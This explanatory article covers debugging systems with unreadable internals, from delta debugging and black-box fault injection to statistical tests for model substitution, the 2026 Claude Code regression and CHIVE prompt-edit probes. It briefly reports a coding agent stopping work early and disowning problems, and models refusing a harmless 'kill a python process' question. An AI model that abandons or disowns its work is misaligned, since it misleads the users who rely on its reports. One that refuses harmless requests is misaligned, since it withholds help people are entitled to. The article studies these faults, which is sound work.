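# Debugging software whose internals have no readable names: behavioural probes, invariant checks, causal analysis of telemetry, and interpretability

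## What debugging needs, and what is missing when the internals have no names

Debugging means finding out why a program misbehaves and fixing it. Engineers have mostly done this by reading the source code, in which they or their colleagues gave names to the program's parts. Some software can't be debugged this way. A trained neural network is a very long list of numbers that no person chose. A compiled program may reach its users without its source code, and a large online service may depend on parts that belong to other companies. Engineers do much of the debugging of such systems from outside, by varying the inputs, checking the outputs and piecing events together from records. With neural networks, they can also try to work out what the numbers inside mean.

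### An ordinary bug

A small program called `sample` is meant to sort the numbers a user types after its name. Given 11 and 14, it should print `11 14`, but it prints `0 11`. In *Scientific Debugging*, Zeller finds the cause with a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program at a chosen line and shows the current values of its variables.

The program prints a stray zero first, so Zeller guesses that `a[0]`, the first slot in its list, holds zero just before printing. He pauses at line 37 and finds that it does. Next he guesses that the list is still correct when it reaches the sorting function, `shell_sort()`. But at the top of that function the list is 11, 14, 0 and `size` is 3, although there are only two numbers to sort. To test whether the wrong size causes the fault, he sets `size` to 2 by hand, lets the program continue, and gets `11 14`. The wrong size comes from line 36, which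 passes `argc`, a count that is one more than the number of values to sort. He changes it to `argc - 1` and the fault disappears.

Every step depended on a name. "The list is sound until `shell_sort()`" is a claim about one part of the program, and Zeller could use the name and line number to find that part and check the claim. He also knew what to expect there, because a variable called `size` should hold the number of things to sort.

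Zeller presents this as the scientific method on a small scale. The engineer observes a failure, forms a hypothesis that fits the observations, uses it to make a prediction, and tests the prediction with an experiment. If the prediction holds, the engineer refines the hypothesis; if not, the engineer replaces it. When the hypothesis can't be refined further, it becomes the diagnosis, which has to explain what has already happened and predict what will happen after the fix. Wrong guesses are useful too, since the failed guess about `shell_sort()` led Zeller to examine its caller. He recommends recording everything in a logbook because people who keep their experiments in their heads lose track of what they have ruled out.

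None of those steps strictly requires source code. Zeller lists five sources of hypotheses: the description of the problem, the program code, the failing run, other runs to compare it with, and earlier hypotheses. Four of these are still available without the code, but Zeller considers its loss a large one. An engineer without the code can observe particular runs but not what all runs have in common, and has to work around a defect because the program can't be rebuilt to remove it.

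### Neural networks and language models

A neural network is a calculation with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. The input, such as a picture or text, becomes a list of numbers. These pass through a series of layers, each of which multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function. The intermediate numbers, which differ for every input, are called activations. The weights start out random, and a training program, rather than a person, adjusts them. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the desired one, changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times.

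Anyone who holds the weights can see everything in such a system. They can print or overwrite any activation, delete part of a layer and run the network again. But they can't do what Zeller did at line 37. When a network is paused halfway through, there may be several thousand numbers to look at, and if the 2,031st is 0.7, nothing indicates whether it should be. The software that runs the network is short and readable, but that is little help, because the same software runs networks that behave well and networks that don't. Interpretability is the research field that tries to find meanings for these numbers.

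Language models are the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same question can get two different answers even when nothing is broken.

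A model is first trained to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers often then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions or write in a certain style. They may also score the model's outputs and adjust its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. This score is called the reward, and a carelessly designed reward can favour behaviour nobody wanted. For example, if graders prefer long answers, the model's answers get longer.

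Once a model is finished, a company that runs it as a chatbot usually puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of whatever the user types. Users often can't see these instructions. The number of tokens a network can take in at once is limited, and this limit is called its context window. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model's output can open files or run commands, and the results come back as new input.

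An odd reply might come from the original training text, the fine-tuning, the reward, the system prompt, the user's wording or random sampling. The developer can in principle investigate all of these. A customer can change the wording and perhaps a few settings, then compare the replies.

### Binaries without source code

A compiler turns source code into machine code, the numbers that a processor executes. The resulting file is called an executable, or binary. The processor doesn't need the names in the source code, and developers often strip them out before release. Sometimes the source code has been lost or belongs to someone else, and the person debugging the program has only the binary.

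Even so, engineers can read a binary in ways they can't read a network. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) explains that on AArch64, a common processor design, every instruction is a 32-bit number with fixed positions for the operation, the registers and other fields. A disassembler decodes each instruction and prints it as text with its address. A decompiler reconstructs something like source code, with invented names. An engineer can pause the program at any address, look at memory and overwrite bytes. In one of the paper's test programs, a file of 1,544 bytes, three instructions pick the smaller of two numbers. Changing a single byte makes the program pick the larger.

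No label marks those three instructions as the comparison, so their purpose is no longer stated. A patient reader can still work it out, because the processor's manual defines exactly what each instruction does, but no manual defines what a neural network's weights mean.

AI systems have become good at reverse engineering, which means recovering how a program works from its binary. *Humans vs. Machines* (2026) compared nine AI agents with human reverse engineers. On two compact challenges, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best human to within one point, while the other six agents were much less consistent. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced a harder test, SRE-Bench, in which an agent must recover a program's meaning from the binary alone. According to company figures in Popular AI's *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries*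 (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of SRE-Bench challenges at the first attempt and 99.2% within four, compared with 55.9% and 68.7% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

Program size is still an obstacle. *Humans vs. Machines* also examined 4,000 real binaries and found that between 1.9% and 39.1% of those in each group decompiled into more text than fits in a million-token context window. Disassembly takes roughly twice as many tokens.

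### The prediction of AI-written binaries

In all these cases somebody once had the source code, but in February 2026 Elon Musk predicted programs that would never have any. Reuters' *Musk reorganizes xAI after SpaceX merger and ahead of blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that he told staff at xAI, his AI company, that perhaps by the end of the year people wouldn't bother with coding: "The AI just creates the binary directly."

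One objection to having language models write binaries directly was portability. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error* (engrlog, 2026) pointed out that a binary for x86, the processor family of most desktop PCs, won't run on an ARM chip, whereas the same source code can be compiled for both. The programmer Mark Seemann, on the blog ploeh (2026), considered this reason enough not to expect machine code from language models, though he found it conceivable that new programming languages would emerge to suit them. I don't think the objection is decisive by itself, since a model that can write one binary could write a second with extra work.

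The loss of auditing is harder to work around. engrlog argued that without source code, reviewers have nothing to read and no useful way to compare two versions, and a crash gives them a memory address instead of a line number. The blog es617 conceded that people already run machine code nobody has read, because compilers produce it. But a compiler gives the same output for the same input, so its bugs are reproducible, while a language model isn't guaranteed to do the same. The blog proposed checking the software from the outside by testing it heavily, restricting what it can access, and logging which model produced it from which prompt.

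The closest test since then is Chacón Sartori's, from November 2026. Chacón Sartori gave six language models small executables written out as ones and zeros and asked for a change in behaviour. The models had no tools and one attempt. Without a disassembler listing, the success rate ran from 5% for the weakest model to 98% for Claude Opus 5.5. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash went from 48% to 98% once the prompt included the listing, so its main difficulty had been decoding the bits. engrlog's claim that a language model cannot produce correct binary output is now wrong for small edits like these, each of which matches a change to one line of source, in a file of about 1.5 kilobytes.

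A demonstration site, llmtobinary's *an AI writes the machine code*, produces whole programs byte by byte without source code or a compiler, but the programs are for a virtual chip that its makers designed for the purpose. With a few weeks of 2026 left, no published work shows that anyone has replaced the compiler for ordinary software on ordinary processors.

Even when source code is available, it can become unreadable. *AI Now Writing Code That Humans Can't Even Understand* (Tangermann, 2026) relays an account from Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis, who watched OpenAI engineers scroll through an AI-written program for graphics chips. The program ran fast and gave correct results, but the engineers could not explain it line by line. This is one visitor's impression, but Nir Shavit of MIT expects such code to become normal. He argues in *Farewell to human readable code* (MIT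 CSAIL, 2026) that AI systems write functions with tidy names because they learned from human code, and that they will lose this habit as they are trained for performance instead of imitation, much as chess programs stopped playing like people.

### Services built from closed components

The code in a large service is usually readable by someone, but not by the people who have to fix an outage. An online shop might rent its database from one company and its payment system from another, and send customers' questions to a language model owned by a third. Its engineers have to work at the boundary, the surface where they can observe and act on a system without opening it.

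*Black Box Debugging*, by James Whittaker and Herbert Thompson in ACM Queue, lists six kinds of data exchange across a program's boundary: with devices such as the keyboard and screen, the core of the operating system, other programs it starts, external libraries, files and the network. Users see only a little of this, which is why the same clicks can produce a fault on one machine and not on another.

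Their example is Notepad, the Windows text editor. Sometimes its "Save As" window opened with no labels on the buttons, and pressing the save button closed the window without saving anything. This happened only when the system was low on memory and Notepad's requests for more failed, so anyone who repeated the steps on a healthy machine saw nothing wrong. A tester could try to reproduce the failure by filling up the machine's memory, but this is unreliable and may crash the analysis tools or Windows itself. Whittaker and Thompson prefer runtime fault injection, their term for using a tool at the boundary to return errors only to Notepad's requests.

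Nobody can watch every call in a running service, so engineers rely on telemetry, the records a system emits as it works. Telemetry includes metrics (numbers over time, such as requests per second), logs (timestamped entries about single events) and traces (linked records of the steps that served one request). From inside a closed component, the team gets only the telemetry the supplier chose to expose, but it can still record each call it sends to the component, each reply and the delay between them. The team can also intervene, for instance by holding back replies, returning an error on purpose or replacing the component with a simple stand-in.

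### Watching, intervening and four questions

Records can show that two things vary together, but not whether one causes the other, which fault injection can test. Suppose that every evening a shop's pages slow down and its payment errors rise. The slowness may cause the errors, but evenings also bring more customers, and the extra load could produce both. The load would then be a confounder, a common cause that makes two things vary together although neither causes the other. More telemetry of the same kind won't distinguish between these explanations. An intervention can, meaning that the engineers deliberately set something instead of just watching it vary. They could slow the pages down at a quiet hour and see whether errors rise. Zeller's change of `size` from 3 to 2 was also an intervention.

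Black-box methods use only inputs and outputs, including the hidden traffic that Whittaker and Thompson describe. White-box methods read or change the internals. Which methods an investigator can use depends as much on their access as on the system. For example, a laboratory can study its own language model both ways, but its customers can usually use only black-box methods.

Someone who asks why a system did something strange may want to know whether anything is wrong, what triggers it, which component or event caused it, or what mechanism produces it. Zeller could answer all four questions for `sample` because he had the code. Notepad is more typical. Its unlabelled buttons are clearly a fault, low memory triggers it, and a refused request to the operating system causes it. Whittaker and Thompson don't say what Notepad's code does between that refusal and the blank button. A programmer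 would need to know that to repair Notepad, though a tester can file a good bug report without it.

With language models, it can be hard to tell even whether anything is wrong. A behavioural anomaly is output or conduct that departs from what was expected, whether or not anyone can yet explain it, and one strange reply may just be an unlikely sample. Answering one question about a fault also doesn't necessarily answer the others. An engineer may establish that a certain phrase in the prompt makes a model refuse a harmless request, and still not know which stage of training is responsible or what the network computes when it processes the phrase.

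## Telling a fault from ordinary variation

An engineer has to establish that something changed before looking for a cause. This took no effort with Zeller's `sample` program because it printed `0 11` every time, but one wrong answer from a language model may be due only to chance.

Random sampling of tokens causes most, but not all, of the variation in a model's answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks. They recorded the probabilities the model computed for the next token, before any random choice, and these fluctuated too. Servers process many customers' requests in one batch, and the other requests slightly affect the numbers. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. So even temperature zero, which makes the software always pick the most probable token,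 doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Engineers therefore have to compare rates across many answers instead of comparing single answers.

### How large a test has to be

Suppose a coding assistant passes 70% of its test tasks and the team wants to know whether a new version is worse. By convention, many testers accept a 5% significance level, meaning that if the two versions are equally good, the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty. They also ask for 80% power, meaning that if there is a real fall of a stated size, the test detects it four times in five. The usual formula for the number of test items, n, that each version must attempt is:

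n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve for 5% significance and 80% power. For a fall from 70% to 67%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.431 / 0.0009, or about 3,750 items per version. A team with 500 items per version would detect that fall about one time in six.

Suppose a fault affects only 1% of requests but cuts their pass rate by 20 points. The people who send those requests will certainly notice, but the overall average falls by only 0.2 points. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, detecting such a small drop takes a very large number of items.

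| What the team compares | Pass rates | Items needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| All requests, modest fall everywhere | 70% and 67% | about 3,750 |
| All requests, large fall in 1% of them | 70% and 69.8% | about 825,000 |
| Only the affected 1% | 70% and 50% | about 90 |

For a fault confined to one slice of traffic, splitting the traffic by slice helps far more than running more tests. An ordinary sample of 9,000 requests contains about 90 from the affected slice. If each record shows its slice, sorting those 9,000 requests reveals the fault as well as collecting 825,000 unsorted ones would.

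Splitting creates more chances for false alarms, so a team that checks a hundred slices at 5% significance should expect about five. The team can compensate by requiring 0.05% significance in each slice, but each slice then needs about 215 items instead of 90, or 21,500 across a hundred equal slices. Choosing the slices is harder, because nobody can sort requests by a property that the telemetry doesn't record, such as how long a session sat idle.

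### Testing whether the model has changed

A customer may instead want to know whether the model behind an endpoint (an address that serves one model) is still the one it served last month, or the one the seller advertises. Providers can save money by quietly substituting a smaller model or quantising the weights (storing them with fewer digits).

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a two-sample problem. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the endpoint, then tests whether both sets could have come from the same source. Their main experiments used 25 prompts, each an instruction to continue a Wikipedia excerpt, with an average of ten continuations per prompt from each side.

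The test scores the similarity of two continuations of the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then computes a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy:

average similarity within the trusted set + average similarity within the endpoint's set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

If both sets come from the same model, answers should resemble each other as much across the sets as within them, and the statistic should be close to zero. The auditor can estimate how far from zero it could fall by chance by shuffling the answers between the sets many times and recomputing it each time. If very few shuffles give a value as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the sources differ.

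The test had a median power of 77.4% against models that Gao and colleagues had deliberately altered. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and some of those 11 were further from Meta's published weights than a different model would have been. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, and it only covers the kinds of prompt the auditor chose. A flag doesn't establish that the answers got worse, because the test statistic correlated only moderately with differences in coding accuracy.

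*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) also found that the test's power stayed below 20% for smaller models, and that ordinary differences in the software running a model could produce false results. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative, the rank-based uniformity test, which compares each answer from the endpoint with typically 100 answers from a local copy of the model. If the endpoint runs the same model, each of its answers should be equally likely to take any rank among the local ones. Customers can't use this test on a closed model because they can't run a local copy.

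Cost was another obstacle to continuous monitoring. Chauvin and colleagues request one token and compare the average log probabilities that some endpoints return with it. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing, and the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Over more than four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints. When asked about earlier suspected changes, two providers said they couldn't share details. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, return these probabilities.

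*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, a tiny change in the weights can break the near-tie, so an endpoint that used to alternate between the two tokens starts giving only one. The test needs only the text of the reply and costs about a thirtieth as much as the best earlier text-only method. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different, 14-billion-parameter model.

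A provider may also substitute a model on only some requests, which again dilutes the change in the average. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask endpoints for random numbers and strings, because each model has its own biases in what it produces. They show that if single replies can reveal the substitute, halving the substituted share roughly doubles the number of queries needed to detect it. In one experiment, detection took about 8 queries at 40% substitution and about 64 at 5%. If only the average shifts, halving the share quadruples the queries, as in the pass-rate formula.

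The newest tests differ mainly in how they treat variation between honest endpoints. Providers choose their own sampling settings and often add a system prompt, so two endpoints can serve the same model and still produce different text. *API-TAIL* (2026) required every test to tolerate a range of such settings. Under that requirement, Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test had no power to detect substitution in 10% of 200 requests. API-TAIL's method scores how surprising each reply would be coming from the advertised model, corrects for any shift that affects the whole batch, and counts the replies that still stand out. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and its false alarm rate on honest endpoints never exceeded 6.9%. It detected nothing in one test setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from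 the developer's own platform.

In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compare tool choices instead of text. They offer a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. When they added a system prompt to an unchanged model, this test raised a false alarm 7% of the time, compared with 67% for Model Equality Testing and 53% for the rank-based test. These alarms are false for an auditor checking for fraud, who wants to ignore a new system prompt, but they would be useful to an engineer trying to find out why an application broke.

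Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe another low-cost test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*. They ask five simple questions with a fixed set of answers, such as picking a letter or a colour, 50 times each. They then compare the answer counts with stored ones using a chi-squared test, the standard test for differences between tables of counts. An audit costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced, and it distinguished advertised models from substitutes well across 240 pairings. They note that a difference alone can't show whether the provider swapped the model, added a tool or changed something else.

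### Claude Code in March and April 2026

These tests would have been little help in the best-documented recent case. In spring 2026, many users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Fortune (2026) reported that users had cancelled subscriptions and complained of feeling "gaslit" by the company's response, and a senior AI executive at AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks." In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the trouble to three changes in the software around the models.

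The first concerned reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long a model reasons before it answers. At high effort, Claude sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface looked frozen, so on March 4 Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its internal tests, medium effort had led to slightly lower intelligence and much shorter delays. A message in the program announced the change, but most users kept the new default. Anthropic later called the change the wrong tradeoff and reversed it.

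The second was a bug. Claude Code normally resends the conversation with each request, including the model's earlier reasoning, so that the model can see why it made past edits. The servers cache recently processed text to avoid processing it again, and discard it after a period of inactivity. When a user returned after more than an hour, the servers would have to reprocess everything anyway, so on March 26 Anthropic shipped a change meant to delete the old reasoning once at that point. Instead, the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the current reasoning was deleted.

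Claude kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless for later requests, which Anthropic believes is why some people's usage allowances ran out faster than expected.

The third change was a system prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it when releasing Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16 because the model tends to be wordy. Coding quality suffered, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

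| Change | In force | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Default effort lowered | March 4 to April 7 | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default |
| Earlier reasoning deleted every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sessions on the same models that had sat idle for over an hour |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 to April 20 | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 |

A user who had manually set effort to high and never left a session idle would have had no trouble until April 16. Performance for someone who kept the defaults and often returned to old sessions would have been bad in March and worse in early April, then improved for about six days before declining again. Reports from such different users have no common starting date or symptom. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in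 user feedback.

The idle-session bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. The company describes stale sessions as a corner case, and a test that finishes within a few minutes never reaches one. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug. One, active only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later gave its automated reviewer the faulty code and the related repositories, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

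The corner case was rare across all traffic, but such a case can make up most of one customer's work. The developer Willison (2026) wrote in a post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that he had 11 sessions open, and he estimated that he spent more time prompting in stale sessions than in fresh ones.

The tests of the length limit were too narrow. Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks and seen no decline. During the investigation, its engineers ran an ablation on a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure what each contributed. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

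Anthropic doesn't say how many items that test had, or whether 3% means three percentage points. If it does, and the pass rate was near 70%, a reliable comparison would need thousands of items, so smaller tests could easily have missed the drop. A drop on one test out of several could also be chance, though finding it in two models makes that less likely, and reverting one line took little effort. Ablating single lines can also miss faults. If two instructions each do the same damage, removing either one alone changes nothing. Anthropic says the length limit caused harm in combination with other prompt changes.

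Tests for a changed model would have missed most of this because they query Anthropic's API, which was unaffected. They also send short, fresh requests, which never include an idle hour. Zhang and colleagues leave changes in reasoning effort out of scope because, they argue, a reseller who bills by the token gains nothing from them.

### The analysis of 6,852 sessions

An outside analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files preceded Anthropic's published account. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* (2026) attributes it to Stella Laurenzo. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), she filed the report on GitHub and Ben Vanik analysed the data. The published text, benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, notes that Claude produced it from Vanik's logs.

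The most useful measure in it is the number of files Claude read per edit, which fell from 6.6 between January 30 and February 12 to 2.0 between March 8 and March 23. Over the same periods, the share of edits to files that Claude hadn't recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. Both measures are calculated from recorded actions, so they don't depend on anyone's memory of how good the tool used to be.

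Other figures are weaker evidence. A script that caught Claude trying to stop early or disown a problem fired 173 times after March 8 and never before, but its author wrote it in response to that behaviour, so the lack of earlier detections means little. In early March the user also went from running one to three sessions at once to running five to ten or more, across ten projects. This may confound the comparison, since harder or less closely supervised work could also lower the number of files read per edit. The baseline covers only two weeks because most of the January logs were lost.

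Anthropic's account supports the general finding that users were right about a decline, and that less reasoning was part of it. Anthropic lowered the effort setting during the period the logs cover. The logs end on April 1, so only their last week overlaps with the idle-session bug, and the length limit came after they ended.

The account does not explain the timing of the decline, because reads per edit had already dropped to 2.8 in the week of February 16, more than two weeks before the first of Anthropic's three changes. Claude's reasoning had also shortened by an estimated 67% by late February, according to the analysis. This estimate is based on the size of a signature attached to each block of reasoning. That size closely tracked the reasoning's length in the 7,146 blocks where both were visible.

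Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team suggested a possible cause on Hacker News. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.6 on February 9, it made adaptive thinking the default, letting the model decide how long to reason. The date fits, but Cherny said that this mode tends to work better than a fixed allowance, and Anthropic's later account doesn't list it among the causes. Users could test the idea by running the same tasks with the mode on and off.

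The analysis's main claim linked the decline to the gradual hiding of Claude's reasoning from the logs, which went from 1.5% of blocks on March 5 to all of them by March 12. Cherny rejected this, saying that the hiding changed only what users could see and had no effect on how much the model reasoned. The hiding and the lowered effort both happened in early March, so the logs alone can't separate their effects.

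benvanik also suggests that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm this, and says that the company never intentionally degrades its models. The evidence is thin: estimated reasoning after March 8 was shorter outside working hours than during them, and the best hour of the day rests on 13 blocks. The analysis asks Anthropic to report the number of reasoning tokens with each response, which would let customers check such claims without estimating anything from signatures.

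## Changing the input to find what triggers a behaviour

Once engineers have confirmed that a behaviour is real, they can look for its trigger by changing the input and watching the response. Inputs chosen to learn something from the response are called behavioural probes. Engineers can use them to shrink a failing input until little besides the trigger remains, or to test a suspected cause by changing only one feature of the input.

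### Shrinking a failing input

In July 1999, the developers of the Mozilla web browser had more than 370 unsimplified bug reports. They asked volunteers to reduce these to test cases in which every part was needed to trigger the fault. Hildebrandt and Zeller (2000) automated this work in *Simplifying Failure-Inducing Input* with a method called delta debugging. The method produces a reproducer, which is a small input that reliably triggers the fault.

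Their algorithm, ddmin, needs an input that fails, a way to divide it into elements such as lines or characters, and an automatic test. The test reports that the failure occurred, that it didn't, or that the result is unclear. It has to look for the particular failure under investigation, because a shortened program that produces a syntax error hasn't reproduced a crash. The algorithm then works as follows:

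1. Split the input into n parts of roughly equal size, starting with n = 2.
2. Test each part alone. If one fails, keep only that part and return to step 1 with n = 2.
3. If none does, test the input with each part removed in turn. If one of these shorter inputs fails, keep it and return to step 1 with n lowered by one, but never below 2.
4. If none of those fails either, double n and return to step 1. When every part is already a single element, stop.

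Suppose an eight-line input fails only when it contains both line 3 and line 6. Simple halving gets stuck at once, because neither half contains both lines. This is what ddmin does, skipping any test it has already run:

| Lines kept so far | New tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8, in 2 parts | 1234, 5678 | Neither fails, so use 4 parts |
| 1 to 8, in 4 parts | 12, 34, 56, 78, then 345678 | 345678 fails, so drop 1 and 2 |
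| 3 to 8, in 3 parts | 3478, 3456 | 3456 fails, so drop 7 and 8 |
| 3 to 6, in 2 parts, then 4 | 3, 4, 5, 6, then 456, 356 | 356 fails, so drop 4 |
| 3, 5 and 6, in 3 parts | 36 | 36 fails, so drop 5 |
| 3 and 6, in 2 parts | none | Neither line fails alone, so stop |

The search takes 16 tests, whereas trying every smaller combination of lines would take 254.

Hildebrandt and Zeller prove that the result is always 1-minimal, meaning that the failure disappears if any single remaining element is removed, because ddmin stops only after it has tried removing each element by itself. A smaller failing input may still exist. For example, if an input contains a pair of brackets unrelated to the failure, deleting only one may make the input invalid. In that case ddmin keeps both, even though the input would still fail without them.

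In *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) gave the ddmin algorithm a 755-character C program that crashed the GCC compiler, and treated each character as an element. It reduced the program to 77 characters in 733 tests. The number of tests can grow with the square of the input's length, so an input of this size could need about 572,000. If a single element is responsible and every input containing it fails, the search needs about 19. They also report a Mozilla crash that followed 95 user actions. Their program cut these to three and reduced 896 lines of HTML to one, in 139 test runs.

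Newer tools mostly try to make better cuts to the input. Among those *AutoDiDact* (2026) lists, Perses uses a language's grammar to keep the shortened programs valid, and LPR alternates ordinary deletion with rewrites that a language model proposes.

The same search works on prompts. In *DDOR*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to harmless questions that language models refuse to answer. One was "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" They removed sentences first and then words, while a small second model judged whether each reply was a refusal. Only the word "kill" remained. When they replaced it with "terminate" in the full question, the model answered.

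Shrinking only shows that "kill" is enough to get a refusal when it is sent alone. The model could refuse a bare "kill" for one reason and the full question for another, so Zhou and colleagues describe their result as a sufficient trigger and not the unique root cause. The second experiment, which replaces the word in the original question, shows that it made a difference there.

### When the same input doesn't always fail

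ddmin assumes that one run settles each test. If a prompt triggers a fault in 70% of responses, a shorter prompt that works just as well will appear harmless three times in ten, and ddmin will keep text it could have dropped. It can also make the opposite mistake. A deletion that lowers the rate from 70% to 10% will occasionally be followed by a failure anyway, and ddmin will then throw away something important.

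A simple precaution is to repeat each promising test. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used ddmin to shorten the worked examples in a prompt while keeping the model's output logically the same. They accepted a cut only if the output matched on a second run too, and treated unstable results as unclear. Across six models and two temperature settings, they removed an average of 65.3% of the characters. Two runs are a weak check, though, because a shortened prompt that works half the time will pass both one time in four.

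A more careful approach runs each candidate input many times instead of once and measures its failure rate. Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) did this in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* for simulations of a lift controller, a wheeled robot and a robot arm controlled by a neural network. They ran each candidate 30 times and compared its odds of failing (the number of failing runs divided by the number of other runs) with those of the original input. They kept a candidate if the original's odds were at most 1.68 times the candidate's and statistical tests found no difference in the kind of failure.

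If the original fails in 20 of 30 runs, for example, its odds of failure are 2, and a shorter input has to fail in at least 17 of 30. A cut that leaves the true failure rate at two in three will still produce fewer than 17 failures about 9% of the time. The threshold is a practical choice, and a looser one would allow shorter inputs that fail less often. Because of chance, two searches from the same input may also produce different shortened inputs, so Valle and colleagues don't claim that their results are 1-minimal.

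Running each test 30 times would increase the eight-line example from 16 runs to 480. Valle and colleagues reduced the number of runs by provisionally accepting a cut after a single failing run. They did the full set of repeats later and went back if a cut turned out to be wrong. They also found that the shortened inputs often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which they attribute to the discarded parts of a long simulation having added random variation.

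### CHIVE: testing explanations with prompt edits

Changing "kill" to "terminate" was a counterfactual edit, a change to one feature of an input to see whether the behaviour changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE, an automated procedure built around such edits. It looks for odd behaviour in a language model and then tries to explain it.

CHIVE first runs the model on thousands of prompts, mostly from a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and samples 30 responses to each. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads all the responses to a prompt and rates how unexpected the behaviour is from 1 to 5. CHIVE investigates behaviours that score at least 3 and occur in at least 30% of the responses.

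The investigator then writes a yes/no question that can be answered from one response, such as whether the response misstates a function's range. A different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answers the question for every response. The question stays fixed from then on so that the rates are comparable between edits and the investigator cannot redefine the behaviour after seeing the results.

Next, the investigator proposes explanations and tests them with about 10 to 15 edits, some meant to refute rival explanations. Each edit gets 30 new responses. Finally, a separate judge reads the whole record and checks whether the question captures the behaviour, whether each edit changed what its description says it changed, and whether the experiments isolate the claimed cause. Karvonen and colleagues keep an investigation if the judge's score averages at least 8 out of 10 over five readings. The judge is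 also Opus 4.6, so it may overlook some of the same problems as the investigator.

Thirty responses are enough to detect only large effects. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit does nothing, the rates measured with and without it will still differ by more than about 25 percentage points one time in twenty. Karvonen and colleagues therefore say an edit changed the behaviour only if the rate moved by at least 50 points, and left it unchanged if the rate moved by 15 or less. They exclude edits that fall in between from their test questions.

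### The `randomNum` example

In one prompt, Google's Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain an animation script of about 50 lines. The script contained a function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which computes `Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min`. `Math.random()` gives a number of at least 0 and less than 1. For `randomNum(10, 2)`, multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma went through these steps correctly and then, in 26 of 30 responses, gave the range as 2 to 9.

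The investigator suspected the parameter names, since a reader who sees `max` and `min` expects the result to lie between them. It renamed them without changing the arithmetic, and also tried several other explanations:

| Prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Renamed to `a` and `b` | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Renamed to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
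| Renamed to `multiplier` and `offset` | 10% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
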